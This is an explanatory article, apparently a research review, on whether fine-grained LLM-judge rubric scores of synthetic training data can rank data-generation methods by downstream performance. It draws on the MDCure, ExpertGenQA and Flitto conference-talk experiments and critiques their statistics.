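# Can fine-grained LLM-judge ratings tell apart data-generation methods that differ in downstream performance?

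## What is an LLM rating of training data meant to tell us?

Synthetic training data is text that one language model writes so that another can learn from it. For example, a company that wants a search tool for its repair manuals may have only a few dozen real questions from its technicians, too few to train on. It gives those questions and the manuals to a large language model (LLM) and asks for thousands more. The model trained on the result is the *student model*. A *data-generation method* is the procedure that produces the data, including the prompts, the examples, the generating model and any filters. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, describes a well-known method called Self-Instruct, in which people write a small seed set of instructions and a model keeps extending it with new tasks, inputs and outputs.

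Some of the generated questions are good, some misread the manual, and many repeat each other. Teams often have another language model decide whether the data are worth training on. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines an *LLM judge* as an LLM that applies criteria or a rubric, given in its prompt, to another model's output. Each named criterion in the rubric is a *rubric dimension*, and the judge usually scores the output on each one from 1 to 5. The scores stand in for training the student model on the data and measuring how well it does, which nobody has done yet.

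### One item and its six scores

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) built a typical rubric of this kind in *MDCure*. Their pipeline generates question-and-answer pairs that should require a reader to combine several news articles. They prompted GPT-4o to read the articles and a pair and return only six numbers. In one pair, the question is how synthetic sandalwood stimulates hair growth, to be answered in three or four words, and the answer is "Activates receptor OR2AT4."

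The dimensions and weights below are Liu and colleagues' own. The scores are invented, to show the arithmetic.

| Rubric dimension | What the judge rates | Score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the question fit the articles? | 5 | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| Coherence and factuality | Is the pair logical, and do the articles support the answer? | 5 | 1/9 | 5/9 |
| Creativity | How varied or inventive are the question's type and format? | 2 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
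| Context integration | Does the question draw on several articles at once? | 3 | 2/9 | 6/9 |
| Inter-document relationships | Does it call for comparing or contrasting the articles? | 2 | 2/9 | 4/9 |
| Complexity | Does it demand critical thinking and synthesis? | 3 | 2/9 | 6/9 |

The last column adds up to 28/9, or about 3.1. The weights sum to one, so the result stays on the 1-to-5 scale. A plain average of the same six scores would be 3.3. A second pair with scores of 3, 3, 2, 4, 4 and 4 has the same plain average, but its weighted average is about 3.6 because Liu and colleagues count the three multi-document dimensions double. They wanted data that would train a model to work across documents. The final score therefore depends on a guess, made before any training, about what the student model needs.

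Scoring every candidate with GPT-4o is expensive when the pool is large, and the unfiltered pool in *MDCure* held more than 220,000 pairs, each with three or four articles attached. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o score roughly 20,000 pairs and then trained a much smaller model to reproduce the scores. A model trained to output a numerical score for a text is called a *reward model*. Most reward models learn from comparisons between two responses, one of which a person or an LLM preferred, and output a single number. This one outputs six values between 0 and 1. Multiplying each by four and adding one converts it to the rubric's scale, so 0.5 becomes 3. The sample code that Yale NLP publishes with the model includes the same weights of 1/9 and 2/9. Training a reward model makes scoring cheaper but adds no new evidence about usefulness, because the model learns to reproduce GPT-4o's opinion of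 each pair.

### Looking at the data, or using them

A rubric score is a form of *intrinsic evaluation*, which examines the data themselves. *Extrinsic evaluation* tests how well a system performs when it uses the data. Usually, a team trains a student model on the data and measures it on a held-out task, whose questions were not used in training. If the system reads the data instead of learning from them, the team gives it the data and measures its answers. Both results measure the system's *downstream performance*. Long, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the two kinds of evaluation direct and indirect in *On LLMs-Driven Synthetic Data Generation, Curation, and Evaluation*.

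Van Duijn and colleagues call extrinsic evaluation the most direct measure of whether synthetic data are useful, but also the most resource-intensive, since it gives no results until a full training run is over. In *MDCure*, generating 35,000 candidate pairs cost about $25, while the fine-tuning experiments (further training of an existing model on the new data) took between 24 and 120 GPU hours each. At that rate, a team comparing five data-generation methods, with three runs each to average out luck, would need at least 360 GPU hours. If it then changed one method's prompt, it would have to repeat that method's runs. Shahgir, Lim and colleagues (2025) looked at less demanding measures in *ExpertGenQA* because they consider fine-tuning the most accurate test of synthetic questions but impractical for regular use while a pipeline is still under development.

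Apart from cost, another reason to use an LLM judge is that it scores each example separately. A training run measures only the dataset as a whole, so it doesn't show which of 70,000 examples helped and which did harm. That makes it of little use for filtering out the bad ones.

*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that most evaluations of generated data are still extrinsic, and that intrinsic evaluation is less developed. Researchers may nevertheless rely heavily on ratings in daily work, since they can use them to settle dozens of smaller choices and then report one downstream result for the final dataset. The survey also notes that many current methods use LLMs for scoring or filtering, and warns that this introduces biases specific to the scoring model.

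A rating used in this way is a *proxy measure*, a measurement that is easier to obtain than the downstream test and is used in its place. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a dataset can do well on such measures, such as diversity or correctness checks, and still fail to improve the student model, or even make it worse. Part of the difficulty is that rubric scores are *item-level scores*, because the judge sees one example at a time. Diversity, which Long and colleagues name alongside faithfulness as one of two general requirements for generated data, is a *set-level property*, which no single example reveals. A thousand near-copies of an excellent question can each score 5, giving the dataset an average of 5, even though the student model learns roughly one thing from them.

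### Filtering a pool and ranking methods

Teams use the same score for two purposes, and much of the disagreement over whether ratings "work" comes from confusing them. *Filtering* means keeping the highest-scoring examples from one pool of generated data. *Method ranking* means averaging the scores of each method's output and concluding that the method with the highest average is best.

An invented example shows how a score can do well at filtering and badly at ranking. Suppose the company with the repair manuals tries two methods. Method A writes terse questions in the words technicians use, and Method B writes questions in polished, complete sentences. Each produces four questions. Suppose also that we know exactly how useful each question is for training, which no one can know in practice.

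| Method | True usefulness of its four questions | Judge's scores | Mean usefulness | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (terse) | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2.8, 3.0, 3.2, 3.4 | 5 | 3.1 |
| B (polished) | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 | 4 | 3.9 |

Within each method, the judge ranks the questions perfectly by usefulness. If the company keeps the higher-scoring half of each method's output, mean usefulness rises from 5 to 7 for A and from 4 to 6 for B. The score therefore works very well for filtering within a method, but choosing between methods by average score would favor the wrong one. B's questions score much higher on average (3.9 against 3.1), although A's are more useful.

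The cause is a bonus for polish that every question from method B receives. One can write the judge's score for a question as

$$s = a\,u + b + e$$

where $u$ is the question's usefulness, $a$ is how strongly the score follows usefulness, $b$ is a bonus common to everything a method writes, and $e$ is random error. When the company compares two questions from the same method, $b$ is the same for both and cancels. When it compares the averages of two methods, $b$ stays. In the table, A's real advantage is worth 0.1 points of score, and B's style is worth 0.9.

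Random error has the opposite effect. Suppose the bonus is zero, but the score for any one question is typically off by a full point. The filter then does little better than chance, because the error hides differences in usefulness worth a tenth of a point. But averaging over 1,000 questions per method reduces the error in each average to about 0.03 points, so the judge can reliably rank two methods with a true gap of 0.3. Collecting more ratings reduces random error but doesn't remove a shared bonus.

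The difference also matters when a team mixes the output of several methods before filtering. If the company pooled all eight questions and kept the four with the highest scores, it would keep everything from B and nothing from A, and mean usefulness would fall from 4.5 to 4. By filtering the pool, the company would in effect be ranking the methods and repeating the same mistake.

In research on judges of chat systems, as opposed to training data, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) reports that a judge's results on single instances do not always carry over to its ranking of whole systems. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on 4,000 contests between the answers of nine systems. On single verdicts the median agreement was weak, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.217. (Kappa corrects for agreement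 by chance: two raters who agree 80% of the time, where chance alone would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.6.) Yet two of the five judges ordered 34 of the 36 possible pairs of systems as the human votes did, while another judge reversed 15.

### Agreement with people is a different test

Most of the evidence in favour of LLM judges concerns whether they agree with human raters. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists the usual tests: whether a judge's scores correlate with human quality ratings, whether it chooses the same answer from a pair as a person does, whether its labels match pooled human labels, and whether it ranks systems similarly. An early result of this kind did much to make LLM judging credible. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* recounts that Zheng and colleagues showed strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time on general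 chat tasks.

*Judge's Verdict* (2025) sets a demanding test of this kind for judges that score the accuracy of answers. A judge must first correlate strongly with the human consensus. Its average kappa with the human raters must then fall within one standard deviation of the humans' average kappa with one another, which was 0.801. The models that passed had kappas between 0.781 and 0.816. A judge that passes can replace a human annotator about as well as another human could. But the test does not involve training a student model, so passing it is not direct evidence that high-scoring data are useful for training.

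An example's ratings may not match its value as training data. A person and an LLM judge will both rate a clear, correct question about changing an oil filter highly for relevance and coherence, but training on it changes almost nothing if the student model already handles such questions. Both may give low ratings to a clumsy question that uses the workshop's slang for a valve, even though it contains the one link between the slang and the manual that the search tool lacked. Human raters see the text, but not what the student model already knows, what the other examples in the dataset cover, or what the downstream test will ask.

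How closely a score agrees with human raters doesn't prove whether it is useful, even when the raters are asked to think about training. Liu and colleagues checked their reward model by asking two graduate students to judge how helpful each of 100 pairs would be for training a model on multi-document tasks. The students' agreement with each other was 0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement dropped to 0.33 when the reward model was added as a third rater. By the usual standard the reward model is a poor judge, yet the examples it selected trained better student models than unfiltered data did.

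To find out what a rating predicts, researchers have to rate the data and also measure their effect on a model. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) reports scores from LLM judges and human experts for question-and-answer pairs, along with separate tests of what the whole collection adds to a model's baseline. Shahgir and colleagues also took both measurements, on questions about American railway rules. GPT-4o gave similar scores to methods whose data had clearly different effects on a search model.

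## What happened when GPT-4o rated three ways of writing questions about railway rules?

Shahgir and colleagues wanted to generate questions like those railway safety staff ask, to train a search model. They chose railway regulation because it is highly technical and because the regulator publishes expert questions alongside its rules. They used 43 documents from the U.S. Federal Railroad Administration, totaling 1,158 pages. They took 147 questions with answers from the FAQ sections in these documents, many of them about reporting accidents. One question is whether a physical therapist counts as a health care professional, and another is whether a railroad must report a crash in which a driver hit a signal stand at a crossing with no train nearby. The FAQs do not cite the rules behind each answer, so the team found the matching passages by hand.

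The team used those 147 expert questions to test search models, or *retrievers*. A retriever ranks the passages in the collection for each question, and it succeeds if the right passage is at or near the top. The team generated training questions with three methods, trained a copy of the same retriever on each set, and compared how often each copy succeeded.

### Three methods, one writer

GPT-4o wrote the questions for all three methods, with the same sampling temperature and five attempts per prompt. The team then removed near-duplicates by checking how many two-word sequences the questions shared.

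The first method was MDCure, the pipeline that Liu and colleagues built for news articles. It gives the writer no expert examples. Its templates call for questions that draw on several texts, and they vary the question type, style and answer length. One style option is a short phrase like a search query, which probably accounts for questions such as "Railroad injury and illness reporting conditions?" Shahgir and colleagues generated 51,100 questions this way. They kept the half that scored highest with Liu and colleagues' reward model, and had 8,030 left after removing near-duplicates.

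The second was 10-shot prompting, in which GPT-4o received a passage and ten randomly chosen expert questions as examples, then wrote a similar question. It tended to keep asking about the most prominent points of a passage, so 17,400 calls produced only 3,658 distinct questions.

The third was the team's own method, ExpertGenQA, which keeps the examples but controls what GPT-4o writes about. The team first sorted the expert questions by hand into three styles: how a policy applies, what to do in a given scenario, and what a term means. The pipeline then works through the documents in four steps:

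1. GPT-4o lists the main topics of a passage.
2. The pipeline picks one style.
3. It draws ten expert questions of that style as examples.
4. GPT-4o writes a question about one named topic, and the pipeline repeats this step for every topic on the list.

The method repeats steps 2 to 4 for each style and for several draws of examples. With four topics, three styles and two draws, one passage would get 24 prompts. In the experiment, 17,622 calls produced 7,140 distinct questions, nearly twice as many as 10-shot prompting produced from almost the same number of calls.

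Shahgir and colleagues define a method's efficiency as the share of its questions that are distinct. Efficiency was 15.71% for MDCure, 21.02% for 10-shot prompting and 40.52% for ExpertGenQA. This comparison puts MDCure at a disadvantage because a quality filter, which the other two methods did not have, removed half of its questions. Of the 25,550 questions that passed the filter, about 31% were distinct.

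### What the retriever learned from each set

The retriever was gte-modernbert-base, a small model with about 150 million parameters. It turns each question and each passage into a list of numbers, and ranks passages by how similar their numbers are to the question's. In training it sees a question $q$, the passage $d^+$ that belongs to it, and wrong passages $d_i^-$. Training reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s(q,d_i^-)/\tau}}$$

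where $s$ is the similarity and $\tau$, set to 0.1, controls how sharply the loss punishes close rivals. Suppose the right passage has a similarity of 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.3. The three exponentials are about 403, 148 and 20. The right passage's share of the total is then 0.71, and the loss is 0.35. Training adjusts the model so that this share rises. The team processed questions in batches of 64 and used the passages belonging to the other questions in the batch as the wrong ones. The retriever never sees an answer, only questions and passages.

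Top-1 accuracy is the share of test questions for which the right passage is ranked first, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which it is ranked among the first five.

| Retriever | Training questions | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small retriever, untuned | none | 23.96 | 55.73 |
| NV-Embed-V2, untuned (7 billion parameters) | none | 29.17 | 60.94 |
| Small retriever + MDCure | 8,030 | 27.60 | 53.65 |
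| Small retriever + 10-shot | 3,658 | 31.11 | 60.50 |
| Small retriever + ExpertGenQA | 7,140 | 36.98 | 77.08 |

When tuned on ExpertGenQA's questions, the small retriever outperformed a general-purpose model almost fifty times its size. MDCure supplied the most questions but helped least. The retriever tuned on them had slightly lower top-5 accuracy than the untuned one.

The gain of 13.02 points in top-1 accuracy is over the untuned retriever, although the paper's conclusion presents it as a gain over the best competing model. The gain is 7.81 points over NV-Embed-V2 and 5.87 points over 10-shot prompting, the best rival method. The last figure matters most to a team choosing a method, since anyone who can run ExpertGenQA can also run 10-shot prompting.

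### GPT-4o's ratings of the same questions

Among other measures, Shahgir and colleagues had GPT-4o score the questions, including those written by experts, with Liu and colleagues' six-part rubric. They plot the weighted averages but don't give the values, so the averages in the last row of the table are calculated from the six scores using Liu and colleagues' weights.

| Dimension | Weight | Experts | MDCure | 10-shot | ExpertGenQA |
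|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1/9 | 4.44 | 4.18 | 4.49 | 4.48 |
| Coherence and factuality | 1/9 | 4.23 | 4.19 | 4.33 | 4.31 |
| Creativity | 1/9 | 2.99 | 3.13 | 3.11 | 3.16 |
| Context integration | 2/9 | 3.32 | 3.47 | 3.48 | 3.43 |
| Document relationships | 2/9 | 3.62 | 3.58 | 3.81 | 3.66 |
| Complexity | 2/9 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 3.44 | 3.52 |
| **Weighted average** | | **3.58** | **3.61** | **3.71** | **3.69** |

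The three methods' average ratings are within 0.10 of one another on a scale from 1 to 5. A team that chose the highest-rated method would have picked 10-shot prompting and lost 5.87 points of top-1 accuracy and 16.58 points of top-5 accuracy. More likely, the team would have treated 3.71 and 3.69 as equal and picked 10-shot prompting because it is simpler, with the same loss of accuracy.

Three methods are too few to show whether GPT-4o's ratings follow retrieval performance, so Shahgir and colleagues go too far in concluding that the two do not correlate. MDCure came last in both the ratings and the retrieval test. The ratings reverse only ExpertGenQA and 10-shot prompting, so they order two of the three pairs correctly. The Pearson correlation between the weighted average ratings and top-1 accuracy is about 0.6. This agreement is only weak evidence in the judge's favor, because a random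 ordering would get at least two pairs right half the time. However, the ratings did not reflect the largest top-5 difference between neighboring methods.

The separate dimensions order the methods no better than the average does. None of the six puts all three methods in the right order. Five order two of the three pairs correctly, and context integration orders only one correctly. The widest gap is in relevance, where MDCure scores about 0.3 below the others. The reason is visible in the MDCure questions, some of which are so terse or general that they hardly belong to any one passage.

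The order of the top two depends on a single dimension. 10-shot prompting owes its lead to document relationships, where it scores 3.81 against ExpertGenQA's 3.66, and the weights count that gap twice. Without this dimension, the weighted averages would be 3.69 for ExpertGenQA, 3.68 for 10-shot prompting and 3.62 for MDCure, which is the order of the retrieval results. A lead of 0.01 is no basis for a decision, of course. But it means that the judge's one mistake about order comes from a criterion Liu and colleagues wrote for comparing several news articles, which has little to do with finding one passage in a rulebook. (Shahgir and colleagues label it as relations within a document, although they describe the prompt as MDCure's.)

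The experts' questions have the lowest weighted average and the lowest scores for creativity, context integration and complexity. Many only ask for a definition, such as "What does 'other potentially infectious material' mean?" Chance could explain some of the shortfall. If the scores of single questions vary by about half a point, an average over 147 of them is uncertain by 0.04, which is as large as the gap between the experts and MDCure. The 0.13 gap between the experts and 10-shot prompting is harder to attribute to chance.

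GPT-4o rated the experts' questions below three sets of imitations it had written itself. The experts' questions are the ones the search tool exists to answer, so the ratings don't measure how close questions are to real use. The low score doesn't prove the ratings wrong about training value, because the team used the experts' questions only for testing.

### Rephrasing the questions

The team also tried two conventional reward models, which give a single score. They gave Nemotron-70B a passage and a request to write a question about it, and entered the question to be scored as the assistant's reply. They then asked GPT-4o to rephrase each generated question in the style of some examples without changing its meaning or answer, and scored the rephrased question again.

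After rephrasing, the scores rose sharply for all three methods, and the generated questions scored higher than the experts' own. Scores from a second reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, changed in the same way. In the first section's formula, the rephrasing seems to have raised the style bonus $b$ without changing the usefulness $u$.

But Shahgir and colleagues report no retriever trained on the rephrased questions, so they have not shown that usefulness stayed the same. Even if the meaning didn't change, the wording did, and a retriever learns from wording. Questions rephrased in the experts' style could be better training data for a test made of expert questions, which would justify part of the rise in reward. A closer match to that style cannot explain the whole rise, because the experts' own questions scored lower than the rephrased ones.

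The experiment supports only part of the claim in the paper's abstract that LLM judges and reward models are both strongly biased toward superficial style. The before-and-after comparison supports it for reward models, but the table of GPT-4o's scores has no column for rephrased questions. The table shows that GPT-4o gave four sets of questions similar scores, which is a different fault from a bias toward style. The team also notes that developers generally train reward models to judge answers to questions, so a reward model that scores questions poorly is being used outside the task it was trained for.

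### Measures that followed the retrieval results

Some of the other cheap measures did put the methods in the right order. The one that Shahgir and colleagues stress is topic coverage:

$$TC = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\frac{|Q(d)|}{|T(d)|}$$

Here $T(d)$ is the set of topics in document $d$, $Q(d)$ is the set of those topics that at least one question covers, and $D$ is the set of documents. For example, if questions cover eight of the ten topics in one document and all five in another, coverage is the average of 0.8 and 1, or 0.9. Coverage was 0.626 for MDCure, 0.726 for 10-shot prompting and 0.944 for ExpertGenQA.

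Two further measures apply a reward model to answers, following a procedure by Yu and colleagues. The team generated ten answers to each question and looked at the worst one, on the assumption that a good question gets a long, coherent answer even on a bad attempt. A third measure is the gap between the best and worst answers, which should be small.

| Method | Topic coverage | Reward of worst answer | Length of worst answer relative to input | Gap between best and worst reward |
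|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDCure | 0.626 | −8.67 | 0.27 | 4.38 |
| 10-shot | 0.726 | −7.87 | 0.59 | 5.15 |
| ExpertGenQA | 0.944 | −7.75 | 0.61 | 5.05 |

Coverage and the worst answer's reward and length all rank the methods in the same order as the retrieval test. The gap between the best and worst answers does not, since it favors MDCure. Shahgir and colleagues attribute this to MDCure's simpler questions, which get more consistent answers. That can only be part of the explanation, because even among questions that require only recall, MDCure's gap is 3.79, against 5.23 for 10-shot prompting and 4.62 for ExpertGenQA.

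Coverage has a correlation of 0.998 with top-1 accuracy, but again across only three methods. A measure unrelated to retrieval would put three methods in the right order one time in six, so a team that tries several measures has a fair chance of finding one that does so by chance. ExpertGenQA also lists the topics of a passage and asks for a question about each. If the team measured coverage against the same kind of list, ExpertGenQA was nearly certain to score high, however useful its questions were for training a retriever. Another method could reach full coverage with one poor question per topic.

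Even so, coverage is plausibly connected to the result in a way that the ratings are not. 10-shot prompting and ExpertGenQA use the same writer and the same pool of examples, so their questions may well be about equally good individually, and GPT-4o's ratings of 3.71 and 3.69 could be accurate. The two sets clearly differ in how many distinct questions they contain and how much of the rulebook those questions cover, but scores for individual questions don't measure either difference.

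The last comparison used Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education research that sorts learning tasks into six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create. GPT-4o assigned each question to a level and placed about 39% of MDCure's questions at the lowest. The experts' questions were spread more evenly across the levels, and the questions from 10-shot prompting and ExpertGenQA matched that spread more closely than MDCure's did.

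GPT-4o's complexity ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, don't reflect this. MDCure scored 3.46, 10-shot prompting 3.44, and the experts 3.32. Yet when GPT-4o sorted the questions into named categories, it found a marked difference between MDCure and the other two, so it evidently could tell recall questions from harder ones. One possible reason for the mismatch is that the rubric defines complexity partly as combining several sources. A question that loosely joins two facts from different passages may score well on that while requiring little thought.

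### How certain is the retrieval ranking?

So far the retrieval results have served as the truth against which to check the ratings, but they come from a small test. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of top-1 accuracy on 147 questions is 3.98 points for ExpertGenQA and 3.82 for 10-shot prompting. If the two measurements were independent, the standard error of their difference would be $\sqrt{3.98^2 + 3.82^2}$, or 5.5 points. The observed difference is 5.87 points, about one standard error, and researchers conventionally want roughly two before they rule out chance. The next table repeats the calculation for every pair of methods and shows the rating gap for each pair.

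| Pair | Top-1 gap | In standard errors | Top-5 gap | In standard errors | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpertGenQA over 10-shot | 5.87 | 1.1 | 16.58 | 3.1 | −0.02 |
| ExpertGenQA over MDCure | 9.38 | 1.7 | 23.43 | 4.4 | +0.07 |
| 10-shot over MDCure | 3.51 | 0.7 | 6.85 | 1.2 | +0.10 |

On top-1 accuracy, which Shahgir and colleagues emphasize, the retrieval test does not firmly separate any two of the methods. On top-5 accuracy, ExpertGenQA is clearly ahead of both others, while 10-shot prompting and MDCure could be level. GPT-4o's ratings differ most between 10-shot prompting and MDCure, the pair whose real order is least certain. This changes GPT-4o's score of two pairs out of three, because the retrieval test settles only two pairs. GPT-4o ordered one of those correctly and missed the other.

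Treating the measurements as independent is a simplification, because all the retrievers faced the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that researchers comparing models report question-by-question differences and their standard error. In that comparison, only the questions on which two retrievers disagree count. Suppose ExpertGenQA's retriever found 15 passages that the 10-shot retriever missed, and missed 6 that the other found. The net gain of 9 questions would be about two standard errors. If the counts were 30 and 21, the same net gain would be only 1.3 standard errors. Shahgir and colleagues do not report these counts.

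*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a rough idea of the likely result. In its example of a 164-question test, a paired comparison of two language models has a standard error of about 4 points, so a difference must be at least about 8 points to be significant. By that standard, the top-1 gap between ExpertGenQA and 10-shot prompting is still too small to be significant, while the top-5 gap is well above the threshold.

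Two other sources of error would widen the margins. First, many of the test questions come from the same few documents, and a retriever tends to get questions about one set of rules right or wrong together, so the 147 questions carry less information than 147 unrelated ones. Second, training again on the same data would produce a somewhat different retriever. The paper reports one accuracy per method and no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of a 5.87-point gap might come from chance variation between training runs.

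The paper also says the test had 147 questions, but none of the ten accuracies in the retrieval table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 147. For example, ExpertGenQA's 36.98% falls between 54 correct answers (36.73%) and 55 (37.41%). Eight of the ten accuracies do fit a total of 192, including 36.98% (71 correct) and 77.08% (148 correct). No total below 192 can produce 36.98%.

The extra 45 items might come from questions with more than one correct passage, if the team counted each pairing of question and passage. Or they might be repeats that filled up the last batch, since 192 is three batches of 64. The two accuracies that fit neither total are 31.11% and 60.50%, both from 10-shot prompting. They may be averages, results from a different version of the test, or mistakes. With 192 separate questions, the gaps between ExpertGenQA and 10-shot prompting would grow only to 1.2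 and 3.6 standard errors, so the overall pattern would not change. But the discrepancy affects the comparison that the case against the ratings depends on.

### Other differences between the three sets

Even an exact measurement would not explain why one set trained a better retriever. ExpertGenQA supplied almost twice as many questions as 10-shot prompting, and more training data often helps, so size could explain much of the difference between them. It cannot explain all the results, because MDCure had the most questions and did worst. Feng, Nishida and colleagues (2026) found in *The Wisdom of Many Queries* that the number and variety of questions per document can raise retrieval accuracy on one test and lower it on another. Training on a random 3,658 of ExpertGenQA's questions would have separated the value of the questions from their number.

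This objection matters less to someone choosing a method, because getting more distinct questions from the same number of calls is an advantage, and the retriever benefits from it whatever the cause. The objection does matter for assessing the judge. If ExpertGenQA did better only because it produced more questions, then GPT-4o was right to rate the questions themselves as equal, and the mistake would be expecting an average score to reflect the size of a dataset.

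The two methods that used examples, 10-shot prompting and ExpertGenQA, had another advantage. Shahgir and colleagues describe a single pool of 147 expert questions. They drew the prompt examples from this pool and used the whole pool as the test, so GPT-4o imitated questions on which the retrievers would later be tested. They removed generated questions that overlapped too closely with test questions, which kept the retrievers from training on the test itself, but a reworded test question could pass this check. MDCure's templates contained none of the expert questions. This difference may explain some of MDCure's poor results, and a company with no expert questions to imitate could not count on the same gains.

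MDCure was also a poor match for the task. Its templates call for questions that draw on more than one text, but the retriever learns to match each question to one passage. When a question depends on two passages and the training data labels only one as correct, the example is misleading. The railway test also did not measure the skill that MDCure's questions are meant to teach.

The same mismatch affects the rubric. Two thirds of the weight goes to the three multi-document dimensions, and the coherence score depends partly on the answer, which the retriever is never given. A rubric designed for search might have included whether a question points to only one passage, or whether it sounds like something a railway employee would ask. GPT-4o might have separated the methods better on those criteria. The experiment used a borrowed rubric, which is common practice, so it does not show the best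 that a judge could have done.

Filtering may also have narrowed the range of scores. MDCure came last in the ratings even though its questions had already passed Liu and colleagues' reward model, which imitates GPT-4o. The other two sets were not filtered this way. If the reward model worked at all on railway documents, the unfiltered MDCure questions would have scored below 3.61, and the gap between the methods would have been wider than 0.10.

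These results come from one judge and one set of regulations. In a different setting, Gwon, Jedidi and Lin (2025), in *Study on LLMs for Promptagator-Style Dense Retriever Training*, had ten models each write eight questions per document, so the sets were equal in size. On two of their collections, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rated the questions' relevance from 0 to 3. Its ratings had no overall correlation with the accuracy of the retrievers trained on the questions. Among the sets generated with default sampling settings, the correlation was negative (−0.48 over 21 cases). One explanation they suggest is that the highest-rated sets contained more near-repetitions of the same good question.

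## Can ratings rise while the data become no more useful?

In the railway experiment, GPT-4o's ratings stayed almost level while the search results differed. Ratings can also rise without better results. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (October 2026), Wonsup Shin and Jingu Kim improved a dataset until LLM judges and human experts both rated it higher, but models given the improved data to read did not answer questions any better.

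The two work for Flitto, a language-data and translation company. Flitto's *Data to AI Solution to Data* gives the company's guiding principle as "AI performance is ultimately determined by data quality", so the company probably hoped for a different result. The practical question was whether two optional stages of its pipeline were worth paying for. Generating a question-and-answer pair costs about 1.6 cents. The two stages add 1.7 and 0.6 cents, which together more than double the cost.

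### One set of talks, four datasets

The pipeline turns recorded conference talks into question-and-answer pairs. Shin and Kim ran it on 40 Korean sessions, 19 on medicine and 21 on finance. It has four steps:

1. A speech recognition system transcribes the recording.
2. In the optional *rewrite*, an LLM corrects the transcript five sentences at a time. It also sees two transcripts of the same audio from other systems, along with official spellings of names and terms. If both of the other transcripts differ from the first in the same way, the prompt treats that as grounds for a change.
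3. An LLM writes question-and-answer pairs from the transcript.
4. The optional *pair filter* removes near-duplicates and pairs whose wording is tied to the session. GPT-5.2 scores pairs from 0 to 10 on four criteria, and a pair passes if it gets at least 7 on each. A model rewrites the others up to three times, and the pipeline drops any that still fail.

Switching the optional steps on and off gives four datasets of roughly 2,600 to 2,800 pairs each. Each combination of steps counts as a data-generation method, although these four methods are more alike than the three in the railway experiment.

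The rewrite stage changes the generator's input, so the generator produces a new set of pairs. Only 1.3% of the pairs in the rewrite-only dataset have a question that also appears in the dataset made with neither stage. The pair filter works on finished pairs and leaves about two thirds of them untouched. The four datasets are therefore two pools of pairs, one from the original transcripts and one from the rewritten ones, each before and after filtering.

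### Judges and experts preferred the refined data

Shin and Kim drew 50 pairs from each dataset and hid which dataset each pair came from. Four LLM judges (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o) and six human experts, three in each field, scored them from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

- **Faithfulness:** the answer is factually right and invents nothing.
- **Domain accuracy:** the medical or financial content is right.
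- **Question quality:** the question is worth learning from, with plain recall scoring low and reasoning scoring high.
- **Answer depth:** the answer reasons through causes or comparisons and does more than list facts.
- **Coherence:** the answer addresses the question.

The instructions told raters not to reward length. The table shows the average ratings beside the results of the downstream test.

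| Dataset | Four LLM judges | Six experts | Retrieval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 3.81 | 3.36 | 0.767 |
| Rewrite only | 3.90 | 3.46 | 0.706 |
| Pair filter only | 3.84 | 3.46 | 0.785 |
| Both stages | 3.99 | 3.58 | 0.748 |

With both refinement stages on, the LLM judges' average rating rose by 0.18 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.32) and the experts' by 0.22 (0.07 to 0.40). All six experts rated the fully refined dataset above the unrefined one. If the two were equally good, six independent raters would all favor the same one only about 3% of the time. The LLM judges' scores also rose on every dimension, by between 0.14 (coherence) and 0.25 (answer depth).

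The order of the middle two datasets is much less certain. The gain of 0.18 has a margin of error of about ±0.13, so the judges' gains of 0.03 for the pair filter and 0.09 for the rewrite could easily be due to chance. The experts' averages for these two datasets are tied at 3.46, although the paper reports that the experts ranked all four in the same order as the judges. Still, a team relying on either set of ratings would have kept both stages.

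### What happened when models read the data

In their main downstream test, Shin and Kim used each dataset as a reference collection instead of training a model on it. For each test question, a search model found the three closest pairs, and a second model answered the question with those pairs in its prompt. They repeated this with six open-weight models (which anyone can download) of 2.4 to 9 billion parameters. "Retrieval accuracy" in this experiment therefore measures answer quality, whereas the railway test measured how often a trained retriever found the right passage.

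Two other LLMs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, compared each answer with a reference answer and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1 point. This is a narrower task than rating a pair for depth or quality. The two models gave the same score 82% of the time, and only eight of the 4,536 answers got a 0 from one and a 1 from the other.

Comparing the LLM judges' order with the retrieval order gives this result for the six possible pairs of datasets:

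| Datasets compared | Higher rating | Higher retrieval accuracy | Same pool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage, pair filter | Pair filter | Pair filter | Yes |
| Rewrite, both stages | Both stages | Both stages | Yes |
| Neither stage, rewrite | Rewrite | Neither stage | No |
| Neither stage, both stages | Both stages | Neither stage | No |
| Pair filter, rewrite | Rewrite | Pair filter | No |
| Pair filter, both stages | Both stages | Pair filter | No |

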